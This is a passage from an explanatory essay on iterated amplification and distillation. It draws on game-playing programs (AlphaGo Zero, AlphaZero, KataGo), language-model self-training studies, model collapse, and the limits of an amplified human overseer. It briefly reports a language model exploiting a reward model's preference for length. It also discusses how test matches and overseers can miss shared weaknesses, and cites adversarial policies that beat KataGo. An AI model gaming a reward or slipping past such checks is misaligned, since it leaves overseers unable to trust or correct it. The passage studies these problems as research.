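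Short rounds help because each better apprentice improves the expert sooner. The batch version used 729,000 expert moves for three rounds, while the version with 24,300 moves per round completed 30 rounds with the same total. Some of the second version's training data came from experts up to ten rounds old, but this did less harm than the batch version's longer wait for a better expert.

Anthony and colleagues reset the network's weights before each round of training, so their "online" method was not a merged run. Their result supports a staged design with short rounds and reused data, but it doesn't show whether carrying the weights forward would have worked even better.

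### Test matches between old and new networks

DeepMind developed AlphaGo Zero independently of Expert Iteration. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe three processes that ran in parallel:

- The best network so far, amplified by search, played 25,000 games against itself per iteration.
- A newer network trained continually on positions from the latest 500,000 games.
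- After every 1,000 training updates, the newer network played 400 games against the best one. It took over the production of training games only if it won more than 55% of them.

If the games were independent, a network exactly as strong as the current best would pass this test by luck only about 2% of the time. The test also took fairly little computation. The three-day run made 700,000 updates, so testing every 1,000 would have taken 280,000 games, about 6% as many as the 4.9 million training games. Anthony and colleagues, who had roughly 100,000 times less computation, considered such tests too computationally demanding and didn't find them necessary.

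AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, dropped AlphaGo Zero's test of new networks. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that continually updated a single network and always used its latest weights to produce games. According to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), this was the only difference in how the two programs used self-play, and MuZero later worked much like AlphaZero.

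AlphaZero beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40. The result suggests that continuous updating can work very well, but it doesn't isolate the effect of removing the test. Both programs trained for 700,000 updates, but each AlphaZero update used twice as many positions. AlphaZero also trained on different hardware and didn't use the symmetries of the Go board.

The two programs are also less different than "staged" and "merged" suggest. AlphaGo Zero's trainer never stopped between iterations, and it kept improving a network that had just failed its test. Only the network that produced the games stayed fixed until a better one replaced it. Other Go programs combine the features in different ways:

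| Program | Network that produces the games | Test before replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Expert Iteration in Hex | Latest apprentice, without search (the search only supplies the moves to copy) | None |
| AlphaGo Zero | Best so far, with search | Must win over 55% of 400 games |
| AlphaZero | Latest weights, with search | None |
| KataGo | Latest to pass the test, with search | Must win at least 100 of 200 games |
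| SAI | One network per generation, with search | None |

KataGo's test, described in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), is much easier to pass. A network no better than the current one would pass slightly more than half the time, while one that wins only 40% of games would pass about once in 400 attempts. The test therefore mainly rejects networks that have become much worse. *SAI* (2019), a program for Go on a small board, learned quickly and stably with no test and only 2,000 games per generation, except perhaps in the first few generations. Dividing training into generations and testing new networks are thus separate design choices, and programs have succeeded without either.

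A test match can also miss weaknesses that the old and new networks share, because the old network can't expose a mistake it can't exploit. KataGo's networks had to beat or match their predecessors, yet *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) found ways to defeat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program.

For iterated amplification, a similar test would compare A[n+1] with A[n] before H relies on the new model. The comparison could catch a model that has become generally worse, but probably not one that overlooks the same kind of attack as its predecessor.

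### What remains in the search

AlphaGo Zero shows that a distilled network can be much weaker alone than with search. After 40 days of training, the network had an Elo rating of 3,055 alone and 5,185 with search. Taken literally, this gap of 2,130 points means that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the version with search, though Elo ratings are unreliable for such uneven matches.

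Part of the gap comes from how DeepMind measured it. The search had five seconds per move in the rating games, but only about 0.4 seconds in the games used for training. The network was therefore compared with a search about 12 times longer than the one it had learned to copy. It also chose each move in one call, while even the shorter search ran 1,600 simulations.

Distillation still preserved much of the playing strength. The network alone was almost as strong as the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in 2015 using search on 176 graphics processors. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026) rates the original AlphaGo's network without search at about 2,200. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo's network is competitive with top professionals even without search.

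A large gap between an apprentice and the expert it learned from doesn't stop the loop, as long as the apprentice gives the next expert's search a better start. In Hex, later apprentices comfortably beat earlier experts, even though the apprentices chose their moves without searching.

In iterated amplification, a successful training run could still produce a model much weaker than its amplified version. A developer who wanted the best plan for defending a network might therefore keep using H and the assistants after training.

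### Language models trained on their own better answers

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model, on answers produced by another copy. They varied how many training updates passed before the answering copy received the latest weights. In one version, they never refreshed it.

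The training method was direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer one answer over another. For mathematics, an automatic checker separated correct from incorrect answers, and each training pair contained one of each. For open-ended instructions, a reward model scored the answers, and each pair contained the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers. Sampling several answers and selecting a good one is a simple kind of amplification, although it doesn't split the question into parts.

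| Updates between refreshes | Accuracy on Math500 | Win rate on open-ended instructions |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Never refreshed | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| 100 | 58.9% | Too unstable |
| 10 | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| 1 | 58.7% | 83.1% |

The columns come from separate training runs, and GPT-4 judged the open-ended answers. On mathematics, refreshing every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing after every update, within the margin of error. Never refreshing was clearly worse. A staged design can therefore match continuous updating if its rounds are short enough.

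Longer gaps between refreshes were harder to use for open-ended instructions. The training set had only 1,000 prompts, so 100 updates went through it about three times without a refresh, which Lanchantin and colleagues found too unstable with their settings. The instability could be due to the small set of prompts or the choice of settings as much as the length of the gap.

Refreshing the model brought a different problem on the open-ended tasks, where the reward model tended to score longer answers higher and the language model learned to write more. Training only on these tasks also lowered Math500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%. When a model that had already trained on mathematics continued with open-ended tasks alone, its accuracy fell from 58.7% to 33.3%. Training on both together gave 57.3%, so including checkable problems helped preserve the mathematical ability that was lost when training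 used the reward model alone.

*Multiagent Finetuning* (Subramaniam, Du and colleagues, 2025) used debate to produce training data without supplying correct answers. Three copies of a language model answered each mathematics problem, read summaries of one another's answers and tried again. The majority answer at the end was treated as correct. The method then trained some copies to produce first answers and others to criticise and improve them. The critics' examples included debates that began with a wrong answer and ended with the right one, as judged by the majority answer.

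Each copy trained on its own successful answers, which encouraged the copies to reason in different ways. Over five rounds, the accuracy of two small models on a set of competition problems rose from 58.8% to 66.0% for Phi-3 and from 22.5% to 28.2% for Mistral. The gains averaged between one and two percentage points per round. With 500 test problems, a gain that small in one round could be noise, but the total improvement is more convincing.

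A single model trained on the debates stopped improving after one round and then got worse. Subramaniam and colleagues suspected that its responses had narrowed to a small range. Keeping several specialised models delayed this problem, but it meant that distillation never produced one fast model with the abilities of the group. The finished system still used a debate to answer each question.

Other methods try to distil long reasoning into shorter reasoning. In one version of the method in *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning*, the model rewrites its long attempt as the shortest correct solution, leaving out failed branches and repeated calculations. Other versions give the teacher a verified solution that the student doesn't see. These versions are easier than iterated amplification because the answer to each problem is already known.

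### Deep Cogito's models

Deep Cogito, an AI company, says it has applied iterated distillation and amplification to much larger models. Its *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) announced four open models with 70 billion to 671 billion parameters. The company wants its models to absorb the results of long reasoning so they can find a good approach sooner. It also trained the largest model on a signal about the reasoning itself, to discourage digressions before the answer.

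Deep Cogito says that this model matches a recent version of DeepSeek R1, another open reasoning model, while using reasoning chains that are 60% shorter. The company also says that it spent less than $3.5 million on its eight models, including data and more than a thousand training experiments.

These self-reported results fit the claim that distillation moved some of the search into the model's first guesses. But the announcement doesn't give the number of rounds or the gain from each, and it doesn't compare the models with versions trained without the loop. Better data or another part of the training could therefore explain the results.

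Deep Cogito's loop also differs from Christiano's in that the model does the amplifying by reasoning for longer, and no person splits the questions or combines the answers. *Cogito v1 Preview* calls the method a promising alignment technique, but benchmark scores and shorter reasoning are evidence about capability and efficiency, not about whether the models try to do what an overseer wants.

### When training data comes only from earlier models

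Repeated training on a model's own outputs can cause model collapse, in which quality falls from round to round. A model with a single number shows how this happens. Suppose it estimates an average from n real measurements with random noise of variance σ². It then generates n new measurements around its estimate, with the same amount of noise, and the next model averages those. Each round adds a new random error without removing the old ones. After k rounds on generated data, the expected squared error is

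(k + 1) × σ²/n

After 40 rounds, it is 41 times as large as at the start. If each round instead generates twice as much data as the one before, the error is

σ²/n × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …)

which never exceeds twice its starting value. More data slows the damage, but none of the generated data corrects the error in the original estimate.

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, summarise earlier methods for preventing model collapse: keeping old data and adding to it, generating more data in later rounds, or mixing in fresh real data. They propose having an outside verifier reject poor examples. The verifier can be a person or a better model, and it only has to accept or reject each example.

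In one experiment, an image generator was trained on 500 real pictures of handwritten digits, then retrained for 40 rounds on pictures it had generated. The digits degraded severely without a verifier, but with one they looked similar to those from a generator trained on all 60,000 real pictures. The verifier supplied information that the original 500 pictures didn't contain.

An imperfect verifier also introduces its own errors. In Yi and colleagues' mathematical model, repeated training moves the generator towards the verifier's estimate of the true value. Suppose the true value is 10 and the verifier's estimate is 11. A generator that starts at 14 improves as it moves towards 11, but one that starts at 10.2 gets worse. A stricter verifier can change how quickly the generator converges, but not the value it converges to. Early gains can therefore level off or reverse unless the verifier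 is perfectly reliable.

H has a similar role in iterated amplification, since H decides which subanswers to trust and what to conclude from them. Developers may want the model to end up with H's judgment on questions of value, but it may also end up with H's mistakes about facts. If H wrongly believes that attacks can come only from outside the network, repeated training could make the model miss an attack from an employee's compromised laptop, as H would.

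Fresh answers from H protect against collapse only to the extent that H adds information of their own. The verifier that Yi and colleagues analyse is fixed and doesn't learn from the generator, whereas H relies on A's advice. If that advice gets worse from one round to the next, H's judgments may too. An amplified overseer can know more than H alone, but it is less independent of the model it is supposed to correct.

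### The missing game result

AlphaGo Zero had a source of correction that iterated amplification lacks. In each position, its network outputs move probabilities p and a prediction v of who will win. Apart from a term that keeps the weights small, training minimises

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

Here π contains the move probabilities from the search, and z is the result of the game, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The search relies on the network, so the π target is bootstrapped, but z comes from the rules of Go. If the network assigns a high v to a type of position from which it keeps losing, training on the results will lower v, and later searches will avoid that type of position.

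In iterated amplification, the amplified system's answer takes the place of the search probabilities π, but nothing takes the place of the game result z. H may rate a plan for defending a network highly and still not know whether it would stop a real attack. A Go program's search also works out the consequences of each move with perfect knowledge of the rules, while H must judge whether the answers about servers and routers together make a safe plan.

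*Multiagent Finetuning* comes closer to iterated amplification because its training labels came from a vote. But voting suits mathematics better than questions with many good answers, such as how to defend a network. Subramaniam and colleagues also had the correct answers to their test problems, so they could see that the single model was getting worse. Developers without such answers might have kept training it.

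The evidence from games is therefore more useful for deciding how to schedule training than for judging whether the training target is right. It suggests that models learn faster with short rounds than with long ones, that continuous updating can be stable, and that a distilled model can be useful for the next round even when it is much weaker than the amplified system. These findings could carry over to tasks without a checkable answer, but only if H's judgment is accurate enough to steer the model in the right direction.

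Developers may be able to create partial checks for some of these tasks. To test models that defend a network, for example, they could plant 100 intrusions in a copy of it. If A[n] found 90 and A[n+1] found only 76, the developers could keep A[n] as H's assistant while they looked for the cause. The results could be checked independently, as in a game of Go, but the test would cover only the kinds of intrusion the developers had thought to plant.
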